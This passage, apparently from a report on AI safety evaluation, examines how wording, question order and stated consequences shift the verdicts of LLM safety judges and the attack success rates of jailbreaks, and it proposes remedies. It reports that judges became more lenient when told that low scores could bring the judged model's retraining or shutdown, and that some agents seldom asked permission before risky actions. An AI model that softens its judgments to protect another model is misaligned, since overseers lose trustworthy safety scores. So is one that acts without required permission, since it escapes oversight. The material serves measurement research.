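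Rewording the question worked because it settled an ambiguity, so this isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. Comparisons of chatbot responses have the same ambiguity. One chatbot might guess a safe dose without asking about the user's health, while another asks about liver disease but then makes a small arithmetic error. The first gives the better outcome, but the second arguably shows better judgment, so an annotator asked only "Which response is better?" could reasonably choose either. In the game, the researchers could check which comparison people were making because the rules determine the points and regret for every path. Developers usually have no such score for a chatbot's answers, so it's much harder to tell what annotators meant by "better".

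## What do these effects do to red-teaming results and safety scores?

Rewording a judge's instructions can change a published safety score by several percentage points, and in one experiment changed it by 24, even though the AI systems' outputs stayed the same. Large differences between systems usually remain after rewording, but the ranking of systems with similar scores can change. Nearly all of this evidence comes from model judges that graded AI outputs or the actions of AI agents, so it is close to real safety testing.

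### From a tester's instructions to a published rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a clinical trial. Evaluators want to know how often a certain kind of attack would succeed under an agreed definition of harm, but the judge only approximates that definition, often badly. Comparing two rates makes sense only if both are good estimates of the same quantity. A trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would be comparing different quantities.

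Wording or order can affect the estimate at several steps.

| Step | Decision | How wording or order can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing testers | What to look for and what counts as a finding | Testers told to find harm may read ambiguous outputs as harmful |
| Collecting responses | How many attempts to allow per request | More attempts magnify small changes in a judge's strictness |
| Instructing the judge | How to define harm and where to put exceptions | Rephrasing or reordering the rules can change verdicts |
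| Asking the judge | Whether to ask about harm or its absence | The judge may contradict itself |
| Publishing the result | Whether to report failures or successes | The same gap can look large or small |

One judge's instructions can contain several of these decisions. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) uses a prompt in which the judge first assesses whether an agent stayed within the user's request, then whether its behavior was safe. The judge must also give the strongest sign of risk before the strongest counterevidence. Query theory suggests that a person following this prompt would find the risk more convincing than someone who looked for counterevidence first. For model judges, the direction of order effects varies too much to support a prediction.

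The number of attempts matters because evaluators often count a request as a success if the judge flags any response to it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for *K* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

The more attempts a red team makes, the more likely the judge is to make at least one mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses with one wording and 2% with another. Over ten harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% with the first wording and 18% with the second. Over 90, it is about 60% and 84%. Mistakes on similar responses probably aren't independent, so the real gap might grow more slowly.

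### How far can reversing the question move the rate?

The reversed-question experiment puts a limit on this effect for one judge, GPT-5, which contradicted itself on 32 of the 300 jailbreak items (10.67%). Let *a* be the number of items on which it answered "yes" to both questions, *b* the number on which it answered "no" to both, and *c* the number on which it consistently found that the response gave concrete guidance toward the prohibited goal.

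Evaluators count each "yes" as a successful attack if they ask whether the response gave harmful guidance, or each "no" if they ask whether it avoided giving it.

- success rate with the original question = (c + a) / 300
- success rate with the reversed question = (c + b) / 300
- difference = (a − b) / 300

| "Yes" to both (*a*) | "No" to both (*b*) | Original rate minus reversed rate |
|---|---|---|
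| 16 | 16 | 0 points |
| 7 | 25 | −6 points |
| 0 | 32 | −10.67 points |
| 32 | 0 | +10.67 points |

Hwang and colleagues don't report *a* and *b* separately. Across all four of their tasks, GPT-5 gave two "no" answers about four times as often as two "yes" answers, and the second row assumes the same ratio. With that ratio, the reversed question would make the attacks look about six points more successful. In the first row, the two rates are equal, but the evaluators would still disagree about which 32 attacks had worked.

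Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 15% of attacks succeed. A model that scores 12% with the original question would pass, but if reversing the question raised its score by six points, to 18%, it would fail. A model that scores 3% or 30% would get the same decision either way, because both scores are more than 10.67 points from the threshold.

A ranking is harder to reverse, because changing the question has to affect the two models differently. Suppose attacks succeed 24% of the time against model A and 20% against model B with the original question. Model A's responses are all clear refusals or clear instructions, so its rate stays at 24% when the question changes. Model B's responses are vaguer, and its rate rises to 26%, which makes model A look safer. The ranking can't reverse if the original gap is larger than the sum of the judge's inconsistency rates on the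 two models.

If two developers ask opposite questions, however, even a shift that would affect both models equally can reverse the ranking.

The limit of 10.67 points also applies only to this judge and these items. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that human majorities labeled 110 responses unsafe and 190 safe in what is probably the same set. A well-protected model would refuse far more often, and clear refusals should cause fewer contradictions.

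Real gaps can be much smaller than those in these examples, such as the 1.67 points between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5's contradictions don't show whether a change of wording would reverse their order under Anthropic's grader.

### Rewriting the judge's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. Half told the judge to check each claim in a response separately, and half asked for an overall assessment. Half of the 12 prompts also described the judge as an expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same set of responses with each prompt. The responses came from six models and answered 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

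| Model that wrote the responses | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Small changes in phrasing mattered more than the checking method or the expert description. Among prompts with the same method and description, rewording alone moved DeepSeek V3's harmful rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. DeepSeek V3 still had the highest rate with every prompt, but GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% vs. 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% vs. 16.8%).

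Copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the collection, caused most of the variation. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by only 4.3 points, so the headline result exaggerates the problem for the most dangerous requests. But 4.3 points is still a lot when the category's average rate is 5.5%. Zhang didn't compare the verdicts with human labels, so nobody knows which prompt was most accurate.

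The answer scale can also affect scores. Padolsey reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that the same item received an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E. On the letter scale, A meant the most sexism, so the change may come from the order of the options as well as the switch to letters.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote the policy that LLM judges applied to records of AI agents' actions. Three annotators checked that the rewrites kept the same meaning. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. For three of the four main judges, the most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions to the front of the policy, an order effect. Making the policy more lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction.

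In Weng and colleagues' study, the smallest effect of a real policy change was more than three times the largest effect of a meaningless rewrite, so their figures don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to both. The more worrying result is that 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts came from neutral rewrites of the policy for clear-cut cases. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes after neutral rewrites, although 31% of the changes it did make were of this kind. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so changes would probably be rarer in a typical collection.

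Some reordering changes a policy's meaning. Weng and colleagues don't count a switch from an "unsafe-first" to a "safe-first" policy as neutral, because it can change which verdict the judge should favor when the evidence is borderline.

Judges can also respond too little to their instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety differed from their priors. Weng's judges did respond to a stricter or more lenient policy, perhaps because both versions covered the same kinds of risk. A stable score may therefore mean that the judge is not applying the evaluator's definition.

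### How accurate are safety judges?

Published accuracy figures for safety judges vary widely, partly because researchers test the judges on different outputs. In *Mood Matters* (2026), the safety judge WildGuard agreed with hand labels on 91.7% of 120 responses to harmful and harmless prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four other judges on outputs from red-teaming attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, their average accuracy was only a little above the 50% expected from guessing.

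The second study used a much harder sample. A first judge screened the outputs, and people labeled only the 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals, which most judges get right, and left many outputs that the first judge had wrongly flagged and that other judges might get wrong for the same reason. The low accuracy therefore applies to the outputs that determine an attack success rate, not to everything a judge reads.

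By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful, about 22%. The paper corrects a reported success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. If a judge reports 60% success and a quarter of its flags are correct, the corrected rate is 15%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. The correction ignores harmful outputs that the first judge missed, so it could make some attacks look weaker than they are.

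A judge's accuracy can also depend on an output's style. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 responses as bullet points, news or stories. People gave the new versions almost exactly the same safety labels as the originals, but HarmBench's judge missed 36% of the harmful responses written as stories, compared with 12% of the originals. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%, while LLaMA Guard's fell from 4% to 2%. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so each one missed adds two percentage points to a judge's miss rate.

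These errors could separate two equally safe models. Suppose two models each give harmful responses 20% of the time, but one usually writes in the original style and the other writes stories. HarmBench's judge also wrongly flagged 22% of harmless responses in the original style and 14% of those written as stories. It would therefore report these rates:

- original style: 0.20 × 0.88 + 0.80 × 0.22 = 35%
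- stories: 0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.14 = 24%

The second model would look 11 points safer because of its style.

An apology can also change which response a judge calls safer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges to compare a response with a copy that began with an apology. Both contained the same unsafe material, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer, while Command R tended to favor the original. When the judges compared responses from two different models, adding an apology to one model's responses changed its share of wins by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the responses changed it by up to 29. The judges are now old, but the result undermines the common practice of checking judges by their agreement with people, because those that agreed more often weren't necessarily less affected by such features.

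Some evaluators report different success rates because they define success differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three models with 50 requests. One method succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a Qwen3 judge that scored how specific and convincing each response was. It ranked first under the search and the classifier but last under the judge. When the researchers read 50 of the responses, they found that 31 restated the request instead of answering it. This gap isn't a framing effect, because the refusal search was measuring something other than harm.

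*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading judges on four benchmarks covering safety, persuasion, misuse and agents' behavior, and found that none was reliable on all four. So it is risky to assume that a judge validated on one test will work on another.

### Telling the judge what will happen next

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told three judges how their scores would affect the model they were judging. One message said low scores would lead to retraining, another said they would lead to permanent shutdown, and a third said high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. The table shows what share of 150 borderline responses to HarmBench requests the judges called unsafe.

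| Judge | No consequences | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

Every message made every judge more lenient on these responses. The deployment message is the most surprising, because a judge that gave weight to harm to users should have become stricter. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so someone reading it might not have noticed their effect.

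The wider evidence is weaker. On borderline responses from a second collection, the changes ranged from a fall of 6.5 points to a rise of 2.4. The paper's summary gives average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points across both collections and all types of response, but its detailed figures imply falls of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. The experiment also had no control message of similar length on an irrelevant topic. Threats and rewards had effects in the same direction, so the judges may have reacted to the extra text rather than to the consequences it described.

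People who review red-team findings for a developer usually know that their verdicts could delay a release. Gupta's experiment doesn't show how knowing this affects them, but it gives evaluators a reason to leave such information out of a model judge's prompt.

### When should an agent ask permission?

Safety scores increasingly cover what AI agents do, including whether they ask before taking a risky step. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios with a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file. The models chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Three computer science students answered the same questions for comparison.

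Pochampally presented 48 scenarios in five formats meant to be equivalent. Across these formats, how often a model chose to act changed by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. One format kept the original wording but balanced the order of the four options. This brought all ten models closer to the students' votes on the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between two sets of proportions. Even when all the students agreed, a model could score worse by giving different answers on repeated trials.

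The improvement was large for GPT-OSS-20B (0.248) but almost zero for Gemini 3.6 Flash (0.002). Agreement with the students' majority answer rose for eight models, stayed the same for one and fell by 2.7 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Balancing the order often made models less likely to act when the students would have stopped, but more likely to stop when the students would have acted. The three students often disagreed and can't represent users in general, so a closer match to their answers doesn't prove that a model makes better decisions.

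The models had much less trouble when a written policy determined the answer. Three of them applied such policies with at least 97.3% accuracy, which suggests that the format matters most when the right decision is unclear.

A high score for judging proposed actions may also be weak evidence of how a model will act as an agent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but when it carried out tasks itself, it ended only 4.2% of them with a question. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so the reason for the drop is uncertain.

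### Do red-teamers see more harm than neutral raters?

Someone told to find harmful outputs might rate the same answer as more harmful than someone asked for a neutral opinion would. The instruction directs attention to faults, and a tester may want something to report. But red-teamers also see many bad outputs, and the hate-speech annotators were more lenient after reading worse examples, so the two influences could cancel out.

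*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) provides indirect evidence that a rater's background affects harm ratings. In the study, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings on average. Personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while features of the prompts explained about 27%. Everyone had the same instructions, so a request to look for harm can't explain the differences between raters. The participants also rated requests to an AI system rather than its answers.

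Comparing professional red-teamers with ordinary annotators wouldn't settle the question either, because the two groups differ in experience. Researchers would need to randomly assign the two instructions to similar people and have them rate the same outputs. If the instruction raised ratings, a developer could still use red-teamers to find problems but have other people decide which ones to count.

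### What should accompany a published score?

Readers can tell how much a score depends on wording only if they have the judge's exact prompt and results from at least one alternative wording. Zhang released all 12 prompts and suggests that benchmarks report the range of scores across several wordings. Pochampally likewise recommends reporting how much results vary between equivalent formats. Nguyen and colleagues call for defining success explicitly and using the same number of responses for each attack being compared.

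Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" to accompany safety results. It would state which version of the judge the evaluators used, how they ran it and when they tested it. It would also report how many verdicts changed after neutral rewrites, whether verdicts moved in the right direction when the policy became more lenient, and how many changes involved clear cases. The card combines these measures into a score from 0 to 1, and the tested judges scored between 0.03 and 0.70. The score depends on the chosen weights, so the separate measures are more informative.

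If evaluators publish a judge's prompt, developers could train models to satisfy it without making them safer. To avoid this, an evaluator could keep the prompt private and still publish how much the score changed under other wordings. Zhang cautions that nobody has yet established whether reporting several prompts makes a benchmark more useful.

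## How can an evaluator measure and reduce these effects?

An evaluator can measure a question-order effect with a simple randomized experiment, but detecting a small effect takes many judges. Most remedies require more model calls or annotators, and none removes every effect.

### Testing benefits before harms

Suppose a developer wants to know whether asking about an answer's benefits first changes how people judge its harms. The developer picks a few hundred AI answers, mostly borderline ones like the acetaminophen answer, and randomly assigns annotators to three groups that all read the same answers.

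| Group | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits first | Is this answer useful? | Is this answer harmful? |
| Harms first | Is this answer harmful? | Is this answer useful? |
| Harm only | Is this answer harmful? | None |

Each question appears on its own screen, and annotators can't go back. The order effect on harm judgments is:

order effect = share answering "harmful" in the benefits-first group − share answering "harmful" in the harms-first group

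A positive result means thinking about usefulness makes people judge harm more harshly, and a negative result means it makes them more forgiving. The developer should also calculate the effect separately for each type of request, in case opposite effects cancel out.

The harm-only group is needed because annotators rate many answers. By their second answer, people in the harms-first group know that a question about usefulness is coming, which might affect how they judge harm. *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2015) describes an experiment in which an extra question changed people's decisions to "attack" or "withdraw" when shown a face. For faces that were likely to be "bad guys", people attacked 69% of the time when they made only that choice, but 59% when they first had to classify the face as good or bad. The task has little in common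 with judging AI answers, but the result is a reason to include a group that answers only one question.

The number of judgments needed in each group depends on the two shares, p₁ and p₂, that the developer wants to tell apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To tell 30% from 35%, the developer needs about 1,370 independent judgments per order. Telling 30% from 40% would take only about 350 per order, while telling 30% from 32% would take about 8,400. If the groups of 1,370 came out at 30% and 35%, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would still run from about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

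These figures assume that every judgment comes from a different person. If each annotator judges 50 answers, one unusually strict person affects 50 results. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. With 50 judgments each and a correlation of 0.05, the developer would need about 4,700 judgments per order, from 95 annotators. That is feasible, since Kern's hate-speech experiment had about 180 annotators for each layout.

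### Repeated calls are not independent judges

A developer could get 1,370 verdicts much more cheaply by calling one model 1,370 times. At temperature zero, most of them would be identical, and at a higher temperature, the variation among them would measure how random that model is. As Kang points out, repeated sampling from one model doesn't reproduce the variety of a human population.

Unlike a person, a model judge can evaluate every answer in both question orders without the first evaluation affecting the second, as long as each takes place in a new conversation. The sample therefore consists of answers rather than judges. Suppose that asking about benefits first changes 6.5% of verdicts from harmless to harmful and 1.5% from harmful to harmless. Detecting this net shift of five percentage points with 80% power would take about 250 answers. The result would apply only to that judge and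 to similar answers.

Using several models adds less information than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use nearly the same correction to estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors)

The main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was much more accurate on a general set of answer pairs, but its errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss, with nine judges equivalent to 2.18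 independent ones.

Ignoring these shared errors can make an evaluator overconfident. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the judges favored one side. In 28% of samples for one type of task, the preference was significant when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each pair once. An evaluator with several judges should therefore average their votes on each answer and treat the average as one observation.

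Repeated calls help separate the effect of wording from chance. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) combined each wording with both orders of two answers and called the judge several times for each combination. As a check, they gave a Qwen model identical prompts but labeled them as different wordings. With two calls per combination, the ordinary calculation produced a wording effect that didn't exist. Their correction, which uses how often repeated calls agree, brought the estimate close to zero.

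They also found that lowering a judge's temperature can make it look more reliable than it is. Lowering Qwen3.6-27B's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the chance that two identical calls would disagree from 35% to 0.6%, but increased the measured effect of wording nearly fivefold. This can happen because temperature zero turns a slight preference into a consistent verdict. If one wording makes "harmful" 55% likely and another makes it 45% likely, the judge may always answer "harmful" to the first and never to the second. Repeating either prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because the verdict would be the same every time.

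### What counterbalancing leaves behind

Suppose 30% of annotators would call an answer harmful if order had no influence. If one order adds four points and the other subtracts four, the two groups give 34% and 26%, and their average is correct. But if one order adds six points and the other subtracts two, the average is 32%. In general, if one order adds d₁ and the other subtracts d₂:

average = true share + (d₁ − d₂) / 2

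Half the difference between the shifts remains, however many people take part.

When two questions swap places, the two orders are likely to shift answers by different amounts. Suppose 30% of respondents call an answer harmful when asked only about harm, but 22% do when asked about usefulness first. The group asked about harm first may still give 30%, because nothing came before its harm question. The average of the two orders would then be 26%. A developer who wants harm judgments unaffected by the usefulness question should use the group asked only about harm instead of averaging.

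Shifts can also be unequal when harm is rare. Suppose the true share of harmful cases is 10%, and one question order raises the log-odds by 1 while the other lowers them by 1. The measured shares are then about 23% and 4%, which average 13.6% rather than 10%.

Counterbalancing corrects averages but leaves order effects in individual labels. If half the annotators rate benefits first and half rate harms first, the overall harm rate may be right, but a reward model still learns from labels that each contain an order effect. With model judges, judging two answers in both orders can produce one vote for each, so evaluators need a rule for ties. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, changing only this rule moved the estimated effect of a lower temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore choose the rule in advance and publish it.

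Evaluators rarely need perfectly balanced orders. Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders of a list of scores with ten random ones. In 10 of 12 comparisons, they found no significant difference in how well the results matched human ratings. Balanced orders matched human ratings better than one fixed order repeated ten times in 8 of the 12, mostly for judges with strong position bias. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%.

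### Is there a right order?

Some questions, such as whether the acetaminophen dose is correct, have a true answer that an annotator can look up. For these, a developer can check which question order produces fewer mistakes and use that order. It is less clear that "Is this a good answer overall?" has an answer before anyone asks it.

Wang and Busemeyer (2015), in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, argue that people often construct an opinion when they need one, and that they draw on earlier questions to do so. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* goes further and calls order effects "not biases to be corrected away". If this is right, averaging the results from two question orders only gives a third measurement, which is no closer to the truth than the result from either order.

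The argument is plausible for overall verdicts, but some question orders still suit particular purposes better than others. A reviewer deciding whether to block an answer may want a harm rating that gives no credit for usefulness, which is a reason to ask about harm first or alone. A developer comparing two models can use either order but has to use the same one for both. A constructed opinion can also become more stable with practice. Wang and Busemeyer cite field experiments from the 1988 and 1992 US presidential elections in which question order affected people's opinions on issues less as election day approached. Experienced annotators might likewise show smaller order effects than people rating their first few answers.

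### The QQ equality

Even when no order is right, the size and pattern of an order effect may help explain it. The QQ (quantum question) equality is a prediction about that pattern. It holds when the share of people who answer "yes" to exactly one of two questions is the same in both orders:

P(yes to A, no to B) + P(no to A, yes to B), with A first = the same sum, with B first

*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the full results for the Clinton and Gore poll. It excludes people who answered neither "yes" nor "no", so its percentages differ slightly from Gallup's.

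| Trusted | Clinton question first (447 people) | Gore question first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Only Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither | 28.9% | 21.3% |

Question order mainly moved people between trusting both men and trusting neither, so the share who trusted exactly one barely changed (0.221 and 0.225).

The prediction comes from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory without assuming that the brain is a quantum computer. In the simplest version, an opinion is represented as an arrow on a page. "Yes" and "no" to the Clinton question are two lines at right angles, and the answers to the Gore question are another such pair, rotated by some angle. Answering a question moves the arrow onto the line for that answer. The probability of giving the opposite answer to the next question then depends only on the angle between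 the two pairs, which is the same whichever question comes first.

At 45 degrees, that probability is one half. In an example by Wang and Busemeyer, 70% of people trust Clinton and 96% trust Gore when the question about him comes first, and 50% trust each man when it comes second. In either order, exactly half of the people trust only one of the two men. Wang and Busemeyer prove that this share is also the same in both orders in models with more dimensions. This equality is an unusually strict test because it has no adjustable numbers that could make it fit.

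The equality held approximately across 72 datasets of human responses in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014). The data came from national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and some laboratory experiments. *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* (2015) reports that the combined departures from the equality were no larger than chance could explain (P > .35).

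The equality did not hold in a Gallup poll that asked whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. The share who said "yes" for only one player was 34% in one question order and 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer explain that interviewers gave background information before each question, so more than the order had changed. An annotation form that introduces a new definition with each question could break the equality in the same way.

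A good fit doesn't prove that the quantum model is correct, because Kang shows that a much simpler process also satisfies the equality. If people repeat their first answer with some fixed probability, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first, the chance of two different answers is the same in both orders. This process also predicts larger order effects when the two questions get very different answers on their own. Human surveys don't show that pattern, so the process probably isn't the explanation for people, but it could be for an AI model.

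In July 2026, Kang applied the test to a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from old surveys. Kang read the model's probabilities for the two possible answers to the first question, inserted each answer into the conversation, and read the probabilities for the second question. For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model put almost all the probability on one answer, above 99% in most measurements. Telling the model to act as a survey respondent made little difference, as it still did this for 7 of the 8 pairs Kang tried.

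These probabilities therefore can't substitute for survey responses. A poll can shift from 50% to 57% because some people change their answers, whereas a nearly certain model tends to either keep its answer or switch completely. The model violated the equality on 13 pairs and satisfied it on 5, but swapping the labels changed the result for 4 of the 13 pairs with answers labeled A and B. On another pair, the model said "yes" to both questions 39% of the time in one order and never in the other, but it satisfied the equality because its two answers always matched.

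An evaluator who wants to use the QQ equality should first check that the judge's answers vary enough, then swap the labels and report the order effect separately. The equality can help rule out explanations for an order effect, but it doesn't measure the effect's size or reduce it.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Extra cost | Main benefit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | One call per question | No earlier answer can influence the judge | Wording still matters |
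| Both wordings | Twice as many calls | Exposes contradictions | Doesn't show which answer is right |
| Swapped positions | Twice as many calls | Cancels equal and opposite position effects | Produces ties |
| Fixed rubric | Almost none | Keeps evaluations comparable | Keeps any bias in the rubric |
| DeFrame | Three more calls per question | Smaller gaps between framings | No test on judges |
| Debiasing prompt | Almost none | Sometimes a small reduction | Can make the effect worse |

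Separate calls are the surest way to stop one question from influencing another, because the judge never sees its earlier answer. They also reduce the risk of a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three model judges with one criterion per call and with the whole rubric in one call. Separate calls multiplied the number of requests by the number of criteria but raised the cost by a much smaller factor. The paper's main conclusions, about whether cheaper classifiers could replace these judges, were the same either way, so the study isn't evidence that separate calls are more accurate. With human judges, an evaluator can give each question to a different annotator, but must then pay more than one person to read the same answer.

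Asking the question in both wordings is most useful for deciding which verdicts a person should check. For example, a developer could send the 32 jailbreak items on which GPT-5 contradicted itself to human reviewers and keep the other verdicts. This wouldn't catch cases where the judge was consistently wrong. An evaluator can also combine this check with swapping the order of the answers. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses two answer orders and three versions of the instructions, which takes six calls per item for each judge.

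A fixed rubric lets a developer compare this month's model with last month's, but it can also carry the same bias into every evaluation. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the order of a rubric's scores and their labels both affected judges' ratings. It recommends listing scores from high to low, or using letters or Roman numerals. That advice needs testing on each judge, since the average sexism score Padolsey measured nearly doubled after a switch to letters.

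Keeping the rubric fixed also isn't enough if the judge changes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models classify 600 pairs of questions and answers. More detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1. Accuracy seldom changed much, so an evaluator who checks only accuracy could miss these shifts. Suppose a test has 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. One judge passes all the good answers and 40 bad ones, while another passes 60 good answers and no bad ones. Both are 80% accurate, but the first passes 70% of all answers and the second passes 30%.

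Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) designed a more elaborate remedy, *DeFrame*, for models that answer questions rather than judge answers. The model first answers normally, then rewrites the question with the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its answer. This takes four calls, while the other prompting methods they tested take one to three.

The main test of DeFrame used questions about social stereotypes that don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response is "Unknown". Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced the gap in bias between positive and negative framings by 92% on average. But a model that just said "Unknown" more often would also do well with both framings, whereas a safety judge usually has to reach a verdict.

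DeFrame's gains were smaller on open-ended questions. With LLaMA 3.1 8B, it reduced the gap in harmful responses between framings from 3.1 points to 1.7. Asking the model to revise its answer reduced the gap to 2.4, and adding a guideline reduced it to 1.9, so the opposite framing contributed little. Lim and colleagues found, however, that other methods often lowered overall bias without closing the gap between framings. A developer could adapt DeFrame by having a judge consider both "Is this safe?" and "Is this unsafe?" before answering, but would need to compare this with the simpler method of asking each question separately.

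Cheaper shortcuts look less promising. Debiasing prompts mostly failed in the criminal cases, and removing the internal direction that Armstrong found disrupted other answers.

A developer doesn't need to apply every remedy to every output. Testing 250 answers with two wordings, two question orders and two calls per combination takes 2,000 calls to the judge. If the order changes verdicts but the wording doesn't, asking each question in a separate call should be enough. If only borderline answers change, the developer can limit the extra calls and human reviews to those.
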